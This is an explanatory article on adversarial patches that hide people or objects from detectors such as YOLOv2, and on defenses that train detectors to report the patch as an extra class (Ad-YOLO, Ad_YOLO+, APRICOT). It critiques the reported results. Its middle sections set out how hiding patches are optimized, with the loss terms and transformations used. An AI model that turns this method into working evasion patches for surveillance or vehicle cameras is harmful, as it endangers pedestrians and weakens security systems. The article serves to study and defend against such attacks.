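# Training object detectors to recognize adversarial patches as an extra object class

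## What is an adversarial patch, and how does it fool an object detector?

An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded pattern, usually printed, that is optimized to cause errors in a computer vision model. It might be a sticker on a road sign or a square of cardboard in front of a person's chest. An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "person" or "car" and a confidence value. Surveillance cameras and self-driving cars use object detectors, so a patch that makes one miss a pedestrian or report a stop sign that isn't there is a security problem.

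Early adversarial examples added faint noise to every pixel of an image, which requires control over the image file. A patch leaves most of the image alone and changes one region as much as the attacker likes. Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, write this as

$$x' = (1 - p) \odot x + p \odot \delta$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $p$ is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, $\delta$ is the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. They credit Brown and colleagues with the first trained patches, in 2017, against image classifiers, which give a whole image one label. Those patches usually fail against detectors. A patch can beat a classifier by being the most salient thing in the picture, while a detector proposes many boxes at once, and the attacker has to deal with every box that covers the object.

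### From pixels to a list of boxes

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides detectors into two families. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") series, predict boxes and classes together in a single pass. YOLOv2 matters most here because the best-known attack on person detection and the first defense to add a patch class both used it.

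YOLOv2 takes an image of 416 × 416 pixels and shrinks it by a factor of 32 to a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell is responsible for detecting objects whose center falls inside it. Each cell has five anchor boxes, which are fixed starting shapes (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016, *YOLO9000*). Some are tall and thin, which suits standing people. Redmon and Farhadi chose the shapes by clustering the labelled boxes in the training data and keeping the five cluster centers. The grid therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes for every image.

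For each candidate the network outputs three kinds of number:

- four coordinates, which shift and stretch the anchor into the final box;
- one objectness score, which rates whether the box contains any object, whatever its class;
- one probability per class, conditional on there being an object at all.

With the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that makes 25 numbers per anchor and 125 per cell.

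Objectness has an exact training target, which YOLOv2 took over from the original YOLO. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, defined it as the probability that the box holds an object, times the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Multiplying objectness by a class probability gives the class score:

$$\Pr(\text{class}_i \mid \text{object}) \times \Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU} = \Pr(\text{class}_i) \times \text{IoU}$$

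The next part defines IoU, the measure of overlap. Suppose a candidate box around a pedestrian has objectness 0.8 and a "person" probability of 0.9. Its score for "person" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If objectness drops to 0.2 and the class probability stays the same, the score drops to 0.18.

That drop is enough to make the detector miss the pedestrian, because the software shows only boxes whose scores clear a threshold. The default is 0.25, according to the project's page, *YOLO*. Users can change it, but setting it to zero displays every detection, which is useless. Several neighboring boxes usually score well on the same object, so a final step, non-maximal suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others that overlap it heavily. In the original YOLO, this step added 2 to 3 points of accuracy.

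Two details of this design matter for patches. First, YOLOv2 predicts a separate set of class probabilities for each anchor, so two different things centered on the same spot, such as a person and a card at the person's chest, can both appear in the output. The original YOLO predicted one set per grid cell, so each cell could predict only one class. Second, background has no class of its own. Most cells in most training images contain no object, and the training loss pushes their objectness toward zero. Redmon and colleagues reduced the weight of these empty-cell terms to keep them from overpowering the rest of the loss. A box with a low score is not reported, so the output looks the same whether the street was empty or something lowered the score.

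### IoU, AP and mAP

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far right, the boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000. Their IoU is therefore about 0.67. Evaluators count a detection as correct if its IoU with a true box reaches a set threshold, commonly 0.5.

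Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Both depend on how low a confidence one accepts, and average precision (AP) combines them over all confidence levels. Consider a test set with four people, A to D, and a detector that reports five "person" boxes. In order of confidence they are:

| Confidence | What the box covers | Precision so far | Recall so far |
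|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | person A | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | a coat rack | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | person B | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | person C | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | person A again, more loosely | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The duplicate counts as an error under the Pascal VOC challenge's convention, which *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* (Padilla, Netto and da Silva) adopts. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve after smoothing, which gives each recall level the highest precision found at that level or any higher one. The first quarter of recall gets precision 1.00, the next two quarters get 0.75 each, and the last gets zero because the detector never finds D. AP is therefore 0.25 × (1.00 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0) = 62.5%.

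If B carries a patch that pushes B's box below the reporting threshold, the third row disappears. Precision at the box on C is then 0.67 and recall is 0.50. AP falls to about 42% because the detector misses B, even though it makes no new false detections.

AP figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. An older variant averages precision at eleven fixed recall levels instead of using the whole curve, and it gives 61.4% for the example above. In a larger example from Padilla and colleagues, the two methods give 26.84% and 24.56% for identical detections. AP also depends on the IoU threshold, so authors include it in the notation, as in AP@0.5.

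Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, so it can hide the damage a patch does. With 20 classes, a 50-point fall in AP for people lowers mAP by only 2.5 points. Work on patches therefore usually reports AP for people separately, as person AP. A detector that also has a class for patches has a patch AP too, and either can change without the other.

### The attack on person detection

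In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé tried to hide people from YOLOv2 with a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, pose, size and skin color and have no fixed spot for a sticker, so one patch has to work on all of them.

Their procedure starts by running the detector on photographs from the Inria dataset, which mostly show full-body pedestrians, to find the people in them. The program then pastes the current patch at a fixed position relative to each person's box, after randomly rotating it by up to 20 degrees either way, rescaling it, adding noise, and shifting its brightness and contrast. These changes imitate the effects of printing and filming. The detector processes the altered images, the program computes a loss from the output,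 and gradients flow back through the whole network to the pixels of the patch. The patch starts from random values, and training updates only its pixels while the network's weights stay frozen.

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, the paper that later proposed a patch class as a defense, write the objective compactly:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D},\, t\sim T}\big[\, J(A(\delta, x, t), y)\,\big]$$

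Here $x$ is an image with labels $y$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $t$ is a random transformation, and $A$ is the operation that transforms the patch $\delta$ and pastes it into $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images and transformations. A patch that minimizes this average works on people and under conditions that the optimizer never met in exactly that form, at least to the extent that they resemble the sample. The loss $J$ has three terms:

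$$J = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The non-printability score $L_{nps}$ adds up, over all pixels of the patch, the distance to the nearest color a printer can produce. The total variation $L_{tv}$ adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, so minimizing it favors smooth color transitions over pixel noise, which a camera at some distance would blur away. $L_{obj}$ is the detector's highest objectness score in the patched image. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which Thys and colleagues set by trial, balance the first two terms against $L_{obj}$.

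They also tried replacing $L_{obj}$ with the probability of the class "person", or with the product of that probability and objectness. The variants reduced the detector's performance on the Inria test images by very different amounts.

| What the patch minimizes | Person AP | Recall at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| (no patch) | 100% | 100% |
| (random noise, as a control) | 94.02% | 87.14% |
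| class probability only | 82.08% | 77.58% |
| objectness × class probability | 42.8% | 39.31% |
| objectness only | 25.53% | 26.46% |

The top row is 100% because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own boxes on the clean images as ground truth. The table therefore measures how many of its earlier detections YOLOv2 loses, not how well it finds people. Ji and colleagues repeated the objectness attack on their own YOLOv2 model, and its person AP fell from 88.13% on clean images to 33.93%. In the noise row, covering part of a body with a meaningless square lowers accuracy a little, so the rest of the drop with the optimized patches comes from the optimization.

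Minimizing objectness worked best, partly because it has no competing output that rises when it falls. The class probabilities of a box do compete, so a patch that lowers "person" tends to raise another class. In one run that minimized the product of objectness and the "person" probability, the patch came to resemble a teddy bear, a class in the detector's training data, and "teddy bear" seemed to overpower "person". Such a patch depends on one detector's list of classes, and Thys and colleagues note that it transfers poorly to models whose training data lack the class. Objectness also multiplies every class score, so lowering it removes the box whatever its class, and detectors are already trained to give empty background a low objectness score.

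The teddy bear label does not explain the whole gap, though. A person count leaves out anyone the detector labels a teddy bear, just as it leaves out anyone the detector misses, yet recall with the class-only patch was still almost 78%. The patch evidently failed to change most people's labels, and the experiment does not isolate the reason.

The printed patch was tested in video footage, where it mostly worked as long as the person held it at the right height. Zheng and colleagues later measured the effect of physical conditions by photographing 30 kinds of patch with a phone at several distances, angles and light levels. Person AP recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 meters. Their digital tests also show that newer detectors remain vulnerable. Across eleven undefended detectors, each attacked with hiding patches optimized against it, person AP averaged 30.74%, ranging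 from 4.56% for a transformer-based detector to 65.14% for YOLOv7.

### Other goals, other attackers

The attacks described so far are hiding attacks, in which the patch makes the detector miss a real object. In an appearing attack, the detector reports an object that is not there, because the patch raises objectness and the score of a class the attacker has chosen. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built both kinds in *Seeing isn't Believing*. For hiding a stop sign, they point out that a box vanishes if either its confidence or its class probability falls below the threshold, and their loss targets both while also disturbing features in the hidden layers. For the appearing attack, they combined two nested patterns, one for distant cameras and one for nearby cameras. Their attacks reached success rates of up to 92.4%, at distances from 1 to 25 meters and angles up to 60 degrees to either side.

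In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, as Thys and colleagues did. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and typically optimizes a patch against another model, hoping that it transfers. Thys and colleagues report that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, while Zhao and colleagues measured success rates of up to 90% indoors and 72% outdoors on detectors they had not used to optimize the patch.

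Zheng and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an adversary designs against a defense with full knowledge of its mechanism. White-box access to the detector alone does not make an attack adaptive. An attacker may know every weight of a person detector but not know that the operator has placed a filter in front of the detector. If the defense is inside the detector, white-box access covers the defense too, but the attack is adaptive only if its objective includes a term for beating the defense. A defense that withstands ordinary white-box patches may still fail against adaptive ones.

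### Reporting the patch

A hiding patch depends on a strong, unusual pattern that is visible to the camera. Because detectors learn to find visual patterns, the defense studied here trains them to report the patch itself.

A defense can detect patches in two ways. The first is to add a patch class to the object detector itself. Ji and colleagues did this with Ad-YOLO, a version of YOLOv2 that has a "patch" class alongside classes such as "person" and "car", so one network looks for ordinary objects and patches in the same pass. The second is to use a separate model to find patch-like regions, which the system can then black out, for example, before running an unmodified detector. Both methods detect a patch only if a network scores it highly enough, so an adaptive attacker can try to design a patch that lowers that score too.

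## How does Ad-YOLO add the patch to the classes it detects?

Ad-YOLO is YOLOv2 with one extra class, "patch", trained partly on patched photographs. When Ji and colleagues built it in 2021, most published defenses against patches protected image classifiers. Some took too much computing for a detector, and others required the patch's size in advance. One earlier method for detectors limited how much an object's surroundings could influence its detection, but that doesn't stop a patch worn on the chest, because the patch lies inside the person's bounding box.

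YOLOv2 is good at detecting two objects whose boxes overlap. If it can detect both a cyclist and a bicycle, it may also be able to detect both a person and the patch that person is holding. Ji and colleagues therefore added the patch to the classes it detects and left the rest of its structure unchanged.

### One more number per box

YOLOv2 describes each candidate box with $5 + n$ numbers, where $n$ is the number of classes. Ad-YOLO uses $5 + n + 1$, and the additional number is the probability that the box holds a patch, given that it holds an object at all. For a grid of $P \times P$ cells with $B$ anchor boxes each, the size of the whole output changes as follows:

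$$P^2 B\,(5 + n) \;\longrightarrow\; P^2 B\,(5 + n + 1)$$

With the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, five anchors and a 13 × 13 grid, YOLOv2 produces 13 × 13 × 5 × 25 = 21,125 numbers per image. Ad-YOLO produces 13 × 13 × 5 × 26 = 21,970. The 845 extra numbers are the patch probabilities, one for each candidate box.

Only the last layer has to change shape. In the version of YOLOv2 that Redmon and Farhadi trained on Pascal VOC, this layer has 125 filters, each of which computes one number per cell from the previous layer's 1,024 features. Adding the patch class requires one more number for each of the five anchors, which brings the total to 130 filters. The five new filters add about 5,000 weights, which is very little for a network of this size, and Ji and colleagues call the extra running time negligible.

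Ad-YOLO reports a box as a patch if its objectness times its patch probability exceeds the display threshold, the same rule it uses for "person" or "car". The box around a patch therefore needs a high objectness score, so training has to teach the network to treat a printed square on someone's chest as an object in its own right. Training on ordinary photographs doesn't teach YOLOv2 to do this.

### Why the person and the patch can both appear

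The attack by Thys and colleagues puts the patch at the center of the person's box, so both centers tend to fall in the same grid cell. YOLOv2 predicts classes for each anchor rather than each cell, so the two classes compete only within a single anchor, and training can match the person to a tall, thin anchor and the patch to a squarer one. The person and the patch would still have to share an anchor if their boxes had the same center and nearly the same shape, which could happen if the patch is large and the camera sees only the person's upper body.

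Both boxes must also survive non-maximal suppression, which discards boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one. The difference in size helps because when one box lies inside another, their IoU (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) is the smaller area divided by the larger. For example, a patch 50 pixels square inside a person's box 100 pixels wide and 250 tall gives an IoU of 2,500 / 25,000, or 0.10. Even a patch that covers 30% of the person's box reaches an IoU of only 0.3.

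Ad-YOLO has more trouble with crowds. In one sample image that Ji and colleagues point out, it misses a patch that overlaps with other people or patches, but it still detects the people.

### What the training images contain

Ad-YOLO learns from a mixture of three kinds of image: ordinary Pascal VOC photographs, ordinary Inria photographs of pedestrians, and Inria photographs with patches pasted onto the people. Ji and colleagues write a training example $(x', y')$ as

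$$(x', y') = \begin{cases} (x,\; y) & x \in \text{Pascal VOC} \cup \text{Inria} \\ (A(\delta, x, t),\; \hat{y}) & x \in \text{Inria},\ \delta \in \Phi \end{cases}$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of training patches and $A$ is the same operation that the attacker uses to transform a patch $\delta$ and paste it into an image $x$. Training then looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over this mixture:

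$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x', y')}\; L_{\theta}(x', y')$$

The loss $L_\theta$ is YOLOv2's own, with a term for the new class probability.

The label $\hat{y}$ contains everything in the original label $y$ and adds a box for the patch. If a photograph shows one pedestrian, $y$ has a single entry, "person", with the coordinates of the person's box. After the patch is pasted in, $\hat{y}$ keeps that entry and adds a second, "patch", with the coordinates of the pasted square. Training therefore penalizes the detector for missing either the patch or the person behind it. If the patch's label had replaced the person's, the network would have learned to report the patch instead of the person, and a count of pedestrians would still be too low by one.

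Of the three training sources, Pascal VOC keeps the network able to detect its original 20 classes. The clean Inria photographs show pedestrians without patches, which gives the network many examples of chests where it should not report a patch. The patched photographs supply every example of the new class, and they show patches only on people, never on cars or road signs. Because a program pastes the patches in, it can also record their positions as labels, so nobody has to draw the boxes by hand.

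### Making 200 patches

A detector that trains on a single patch may learn only that one pattern. Ji and colleagues wanted patches that varied and that also worked as attacks, and they obtained them by borrowing a method that usually serves defenders. In adversarial training, one repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it on the results, and the product is a sturdier model. They write the patch version as

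$$\max_{\delta}\, \min_{\theta}\; \sum_x \big[\, L_\theta(x, y) + L_\theta(A(\delta, x, t), y) \,\big]$$

and alternate between its two halves. The minimization retrains the detector on clean and patched images, and the maximization searches for a patch that hurts the retrained detector. Here the patched images keep the ordinary label $y$, so these models learn to see the person despite the patch but have no patch class. The procedure ran as follows.

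1. Train YOLOv2 on Pascal VOC. This gives the model M0.
2. Attack M0 with the method of Thys and colleagues, using the Inria photographs and minimizing objectness.
3. Paste the resulting patches at random into the Inria images and retrain YOLOv2 on these together with Pascal VOC. This gives M1.
4. Repeat the attack and the retraining twice more, which gives M2 and M3.

Each retrained model is more robust to the earlier patches, so the next attack needs a different pattern. Ji and colleagues report that patches made against different models look very different, and that each patch they display is effective against M0, the original detector.

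They ran five attacks on each of the four models, starting each attack from a different random patch and saving the patch ten times at equal intervals. This produced 200 patches, which they call Inria-Patch. They used 160 to train Ad-YOLO and kept 40 for testing.

The weak point is how the 200 patches were split into 160 for training and 40 held out. Ten snapshots from one optimization run are ten stages of the same picture. The learning rate falls by a factor of ten every 50 epochs, so the pixels change less and less, and the later snapshots should be nearly identical. Ji and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the snapshots from a run on the same side of the split. If they divided the patches at random, a held-out patch would on average have about seven of the nine other snapshots from its run in the training set.

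A more careful split would only partly solve this. The dataset has 50 patches made against each of the four models, and only 40 patches are held out, so any split leaves at least ten patches per model in the training set. Ji and colleagues observe that patches made against the same model differ relatively little, so their "unseen" patches may be near copies of training patches. At best, they are new patches from the same attack on the same models.

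### How well it finds people and patches

Ad-YOLO's patch AP is 83.91% on Inria test photographs with held-out patches pasted in. Its person AP on clean Inria test photographs is 86.91%, so it finds patches almost as reliably as it finds unobstructed people. Adding the patch class lowers person AP on clean photographs only slightly, since YOLOv2 scores 88.13% on the same set.

Ad-YOLO could detect a patch but miss the person, so Ji and colleagues also measured person AP on patched images. They tested photographs that Ad-YOLO had and had not trained on, each with patches it had and had not trained on.

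| Photographs | Patches | Person AP |
|---|---|---|
| training set | training set | 79.70% |
| test set | training set | 78.70% |
| training set | held out | 78.63% |
| test set | held out | 77.82% |

The score drops by one point with new photographs, about one point with held-out patches, and just under two points with both. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that the defense generalizes to new people and new patches. The evidence is reasonable for people, because the test photographs are separate from the training ones. For patches, its strength depends on how much the held-out patches differ from the training patches, since near copies would also produce a small drop.

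The table also shows that even on photographs and patches from its own training set, Ad-YOLO's person AP is 79.70%, about seven points below its AP on clean test photographs. Unfamiliar photographs or patches cannot explain that loss. Some of it probably occurs because the patch covers part of the body, whatever its pattern. Thys and colleagues found that a patch of random noise lowered YOLOv2's recall from 100% to 87.14%, although losses in recall and AP are not strictly comparable. Ji and colleagues did not test a noise patch on Ad-YOLO, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the optimized pattern and how much from the covered torso.

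### The white-box test

Next they attacked each detector directly, using the same objectness-minimizing method with full access to the weights. YOLOv2's person AP dropped 54 points to 33.93%. A new patch optimized against Ad-YOLO cut its person AP by under 7 points, from 86.91% to about 80.3%. Three models trained to detect people despite patches, but without a patch class, fell in between.

This is the paper's main result, and the effect is large. If the extra class only let the detector recognize old patches, a new patch made to attack Ad-YOLO should have hurt its detection far more.

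Ad-YOLO had a person AP of 77.82% on the test photographs with the held-out patches, which Ji and colleagues had made against other models, and about 80.3% with the patch made specifically against it. An attacker with full access could also use the held-out patches, and should therefore do at least as well. So 80.3% is not a worst case, and the white-box optimization evidently did not find the most harmful patch available. This may be partly because the attack only lowered objectness in the way that had worked on plain YOLOv2, with no term aimed at the patch class.

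### The physical test

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed patches chosen at random from the 40 held-out ones and placed them on people's chests in two scenes. They ran YOLOv2 and Ad-YOLO on the resulting images and published eight pictures, four for each detector. YOLOv2 misses the wearers, while Ad-YOLO detects both the wearers and the patches.

They report no AP for this test, nor the number of frames, the distances or the number of misses. The pictures show that a detector trained entirely on digitally pasted patches can recognize a printed one through a camera, which was not guaranteed, but they don't show how often it does. The abstract's claim of "excellent generalization ability" goes well beyond this evidence. The printed patches also came from the same 200, so the doubt about the split applies here too.

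### Ad_YOLO+

Ad-YOLO deals with pedestrians and uses a detector from 2016. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*, applied the idea to robots that follow a moving target, such as a drone that keeps a car in view. A hiding patch on the car makes the drone's controller lose track of it. Their detector, Ad_YOLO+, starts from YOLOv5x, the largest version of a later YOLO model.

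Gu and colleagues describe the change to the network in two ways. They add a patch category to the file that lists the training classes, and they add a "patch detection layer" at the end of the network. This layer outputs class probabilities that include the patch, so it seems to do the same job as Ad-YOLO's extra number per box. The rest of the description is confusing because it gives the network 24 convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. That fits the original YOLO of 2015, but Redmon and Farhadi had already removed the fully connected layers in YOLOv2.

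The training data changed more than the network did. Gu and colleagues combined COCO, which contains everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, with patched images from VisDrone-2019, which contains photographs taken from drones. To make the patched images, they detected objects with a pretrained YOLOv5s and pasted a patch at the center of each detected box, scaled to cover 30% of its area. Vehicles as well as pedestrians carry patches in this set. They first trained the ordinary detector on COCO without the patch layer, then trained the full model starting from those weights. In this second stage, each batch was 80% clean images and 20% patched images, to protect accuracy on clean images. Ji and colleagues don't give the proportions for their own mixture.

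Gu and colleagues also describe their training as a contest in which the detector's weights and the patch improve against each other, but neither of their step-by-step listings updates the patch. One pastes a finished patch into the images, and the other updates only the weights. In this respect Ad_YOLO+ looks like a step back from Ad-YOLO, whose training patches came from attacks on four successively retrained models.

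In the Ad_YOLO+ paper, an "adaptive" patch is one whose size and position follow the target from frame to frame. This differs from the sense used so far, in which an adaptive attack takes the defense into account when it optimizes the pattern. The patches in the paper's tests came from attacks on undefended YOLOv5 models, which Ad_YOLO+ then replaced in the simulation. Patches that follow a target are harder to deal with than stationary ones, but nobody had optimized these to beat Ad_YOLO+.

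### The results for Ad_YOLO+

In AirSim, a photo-realistic simulator, Gu and colleagues report an average precision (AP) of 71.44% for the tracked target with Ad_YOLO+, against 8.76% with YOLOv5s. On their own patched dataset, Ad_YOLO+ detected patches with an AP of 85.35%, close to the 83.91% Ad-YOLO reached on a very different dataset. Ad_YOLO+ differs from YOLOv5s in two ways, because it adds the patch class and also uses a much larger network. An undefended YOLOv5x would have been a more natural baseline.

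Accuracy under attack depended on the size of the patch. It was highest, at 80.18%, for a stationary target. With a patch covering 30% of the target, accuracy was 1.71 points lower when the target moved. With a patch covering 50%, it dropped sharply. Ad_YOLO+ had similar robust accuracy, between 64.34% and 68.03%, against patches made to attack each of the five sizes of YOLOv5.

The size of the underlying network mattered a great deal, if the reported numbers are right. Gu and colleagues added the patch layer to all five versions of YOLOv5 and tested them on patched VisDrone images. The mAP was 74.63% for the largest version, 67.1% for the next and 59.13% for the middle one. For the two smallest versions it was 0.18% and 0.02%, so they detected almost nothing. Gu and colleagues conclude that YOLOv5x works best but don't explain why the two smallest versions failed. If the failure is real,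 adding a patch class could ruin a detector small enough to run on a cheap camera or a light drone.

It is hard to know whether it is real, because three values in the table on the five backbones also appear in an earlier table on the strength of the attack against undefended detectors. In the backbone table, 59.13%, 78.91% and 85.4% are one mAP and two clean accuracies. The earlier table measures different quantities, so three exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

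There is a clearer problem with Gu and colleagues' claim that Ad_YOLO+ beats Ad-YOLO by 2.28 points in provable robustness and 2.61 points in clean accuracy. The supporting table, captioned as results on the COCO test set, compares YOLOv5x, Ad_YOLO and Ad_YOLO+. But most of the numbers in its first two rows match, to two decimal places, those that Ji and colleagues had published for YOLOv2 and Ad-YOLO on the Pascal VOC 2007 test set.

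| Value | Label in Gu and colleagues' table | What Ji and colleagues had measured |
|---|---|---|
| 83.18% | YOLOv5x, giraffe | YOLOv2, airplane |
| 80.53% | YOLOv5x, zebra | YOLOv2, bicycle |
| 72.02% | YOLOv5x, mAP | YOLOv2, television |
| 72.35% | Ad_YOLO, mAP | Ad-YOLO, mAP on clean images |

Pascal VOC has no giraffes or zebras. The two claimed improvements come from the last two rows. Ad_YOLO+ has an mAP of 74.63%, and 74.63 − 72.35 = 2.28, while 74.63 − 72.02 = 2.61. The "clean accuracy" gain is the difference between the mAP of Ad_YOLO+ and the AP of a 2016 detector on television sets. The "provable robustness" gain is the difference between the mAPs of two networks tested on different images, and the images used for Ad-YOLO's figure contained no patches. Neither difference shows which defense resists patches better. Gu and colleagues did not run a fair test, which would train both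 defenses on the same images and attack them with the same patches.

### What "provable" would have to mean

Gu and colleagues correctly state the established meaning of "provable" in this field. They define provable robustness accuracy as the share of test cases for which one can mathematically guarantee that the model keeps its prediction under attack. They cite *DetectorGuard* (2021), by Xiang and Mittal, for the metric, and that paper shows what such a guarantee involves.

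DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector next to a second network that estimates, for each location in the image, whether an object is there. If the second network finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alarm. The guarantee depends on how the second network is built. Each of its internal features sees only a small window of the image, $r$ pixels wide, and neighboring windows are $s$ pixels apart. A patch $p$ pixels wide can then reach at most

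$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. With a patch of 32 pixels, windows of 33 pixels and a spacing of 8, that is 8 features out of 48 along each side of the image.

To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal consider every position the patch could take. For each position, they set the evidence from all the features the patch could affect to zero. This is the worst an attacker can do, because the network clips negative evidence. If enough evidence remains at every position, the object is certified, which means no patch of that size, whatever its pattern, can hide it without setting off the alarm. The procedure doesn't run any attacks, so a stronger attack cannot invalidate the result.

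A certificate must also state which attacks it covers. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) emphasize this in *ObjectSeeker* for their own defense, which divides the image along each of a fixed set of lines, blanks out one side at a time, and runs an ordinary detector on the other. At least some of the remaining sides should be free of the patch, so the defense can run without knowing the patch's size or position, but the certificate needs both. They call certification against an unknown patch impossible, since nobody can guarantee anything against an attacker of unlimited capability.

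Ad_YOLO+ has no mechanism for guaranteeing accuracy against patches. Gu and colleagues list a verification procedure among their contributions, but the two procedures they give only generate training images and update the weights. YOLOv5x is a conventional detector that doesn't limit how far a patch's influence can spread through its features. The abstract reports 74.63% provable accuracy against square patches anywhere in the image, but the paper elsewhere gives the same figure as an ordinary mAP. The figure is best read as a measurement against the particular patches in the test, and it does not support the claim of a provable improvement over Ad-YOLO.

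The size of the number should also have raised suspicion. With YOLOv4 as its ordinary detector, DetectorGuard could certify only 7.5% of the objects in Pascal VOC and 1.9% of those in COCO against a patch placed on the object. That patch was 32 pixels square in a 416-pixel image, about 0.6% of the image's area. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because many objects in these datasets are small, and Xiang and Mittal note that 44% of those in COCO are smaller than the patch. ObjectSeeker improved on DetectorGuard's certified results by a factor of roughly two to six. Truly certifying three quarters of all objects against patches that cover 30% of each one would have been a far larger breakthrough than anything else Gu and colleagues claim.

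Zheng and colleagues class Ad-YOLO as an empirical defense, meaning one supported by tests against actual patches, and Ad_YOLO+ is one too. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual objection that a new attack can compromise such defenses, sometimes easily. However, Ad-YOLO handles patches that cover a good part of a person's chest with little loss of clean accuracy, while the certified methods protect only a minority of objects against much smaller patches. Ad-YOLO's success depends on how closely the attacker's patch resembles the ones in training. Gu and colleagues found this limit themselves when Ad_YOLO+ failed to detect, on various kinds of object, patches they had made from image collections other than the one used in training.

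## What does a detector learn when "patch" becomes a class?

More than a year before Ji and colleagues introduced Ad-YOLO, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, trained a detector to report patches alongside the 80 ordinary classes of COCO. They also trained the same detector on patches of random noise, which are not designed to fool anything, a control that Ji and colleagues did not run.

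### Photographs of printed patches

APRICOT is a set of 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches. Twenty volunteers took them with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors, from distances and angles they chose. Each photograph contains one patch, which usually fills about 2% of it. All 60 are appearing patches, each targeting one of ten objects, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. For every object, Braunegg and colleagues optimized a square patch and a round one against each of three detectors: Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detectors SSD and RetinaNet.

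Most of the patches failed as attacks once they were printed. Faster R-CNN, the easiest of the three detectors to fool, reported the intended object at the patch in only 11% of the photographs and an object of any class there in 38%. For SSD, the figures were 2% and 17%.

The dataset has no training split because photographing enough patches would have cost too much, so Braunegg and colleagues trained on synthetic images. They pasted patches onto COCO's training photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, then used these images to fine-tune a Faster R-CNN already trained on COCO's classes. This was a different model from the three that the printed patches attack.

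The experiments varied the pattern of the training patches and the detector's task. The patterns were adversarial patches at full intensity, adversarial patches over a range of intensities, and Gaussian noise. Joint detectors had to detect both patches and COCO objects, while patch-only detectors had to detect only patches. The test used 873 photographs of 54 patches, and the remaining six patches were set aside for development.

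| Detector | Patches in training | Patch AP at IoU 0.5 | Recall at IoU 0.5 | Patch AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joint | adversarial, full intensity | 94.3% | 98.1% | 68.6% |
| joint | adversarial, mixed intensity | 93.7% | 97.6% | 67.0% |
| joint | Gaussian noise | 93.6% | 97.9% | 63.5% |
| patch only | adversarial, full intensity | 73.9% | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| patch only | adversarial, mixed intensity | 61.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
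| patch only | Gaussian noise | 47.8% | 74.2% | 32.9% |

### What the noise patches show

The joint detector trained on noise reached a patch AP of 93.6%, less than one point below the best result. Noise contains no trace of an attack, so this detector cannot have learned what makes a pattern fool a network. Braunegg and colleagues conclude that a patch's shape, color and intensity of texture are enough to detect it. The joint detectors also found about 98% of the patches, although most of those patches had failed as attacks. Such detectors therefore recognize a patch by how it looks, whether or not it works as an attack.

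A patch that has to work in print, at a distance and in changing light tends to be garish. A detector can learn to recognize garishness without seeing any real attacks, which helps a defender who doesn't know the attacker's method. But ordinary objects can be garish too, and the highest-scoring false alarms that Braunegg and colleagues examined were mostly colorful objects with a lot of texture. They also warn that an attacker could probably evade the detector by making patches whose colors and textures are closer to those of natural scenes.

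The claim that appearance is enough holds only for the joint detector. Among the patch-only detectors, training on noise instead of full-intensity adversarial patches lowered AP at IoU 0.5 by 26 points.

The other qualification concerns how well the boxes fit. Averaging AP over stricter IoU thresholds, up to 0.95, widens the gap between the best joint detector and the noise-trained one from 0.7 points to 5.1. The network seems to learn roughly where a patch is from noise, and more about where the patch ends from adversarial patches. A loose box is good enough to raise an alarm, as Braunegg and colleagues argue, but it is less helpful to a system that has to cover up the patch.

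### Why it helps to know about kites

Joint training improved every version of the detector by 20 to 46 points at IoU 0.5. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that modeling normal objects reduces false alarms. The likely mechanism is competition between classes. A patch-only detector labels every region "patch" or "background", so it has to group kites with sky and pavement. A joint detector has a separate class for kites, and training penalizes it for confusing them with patches.

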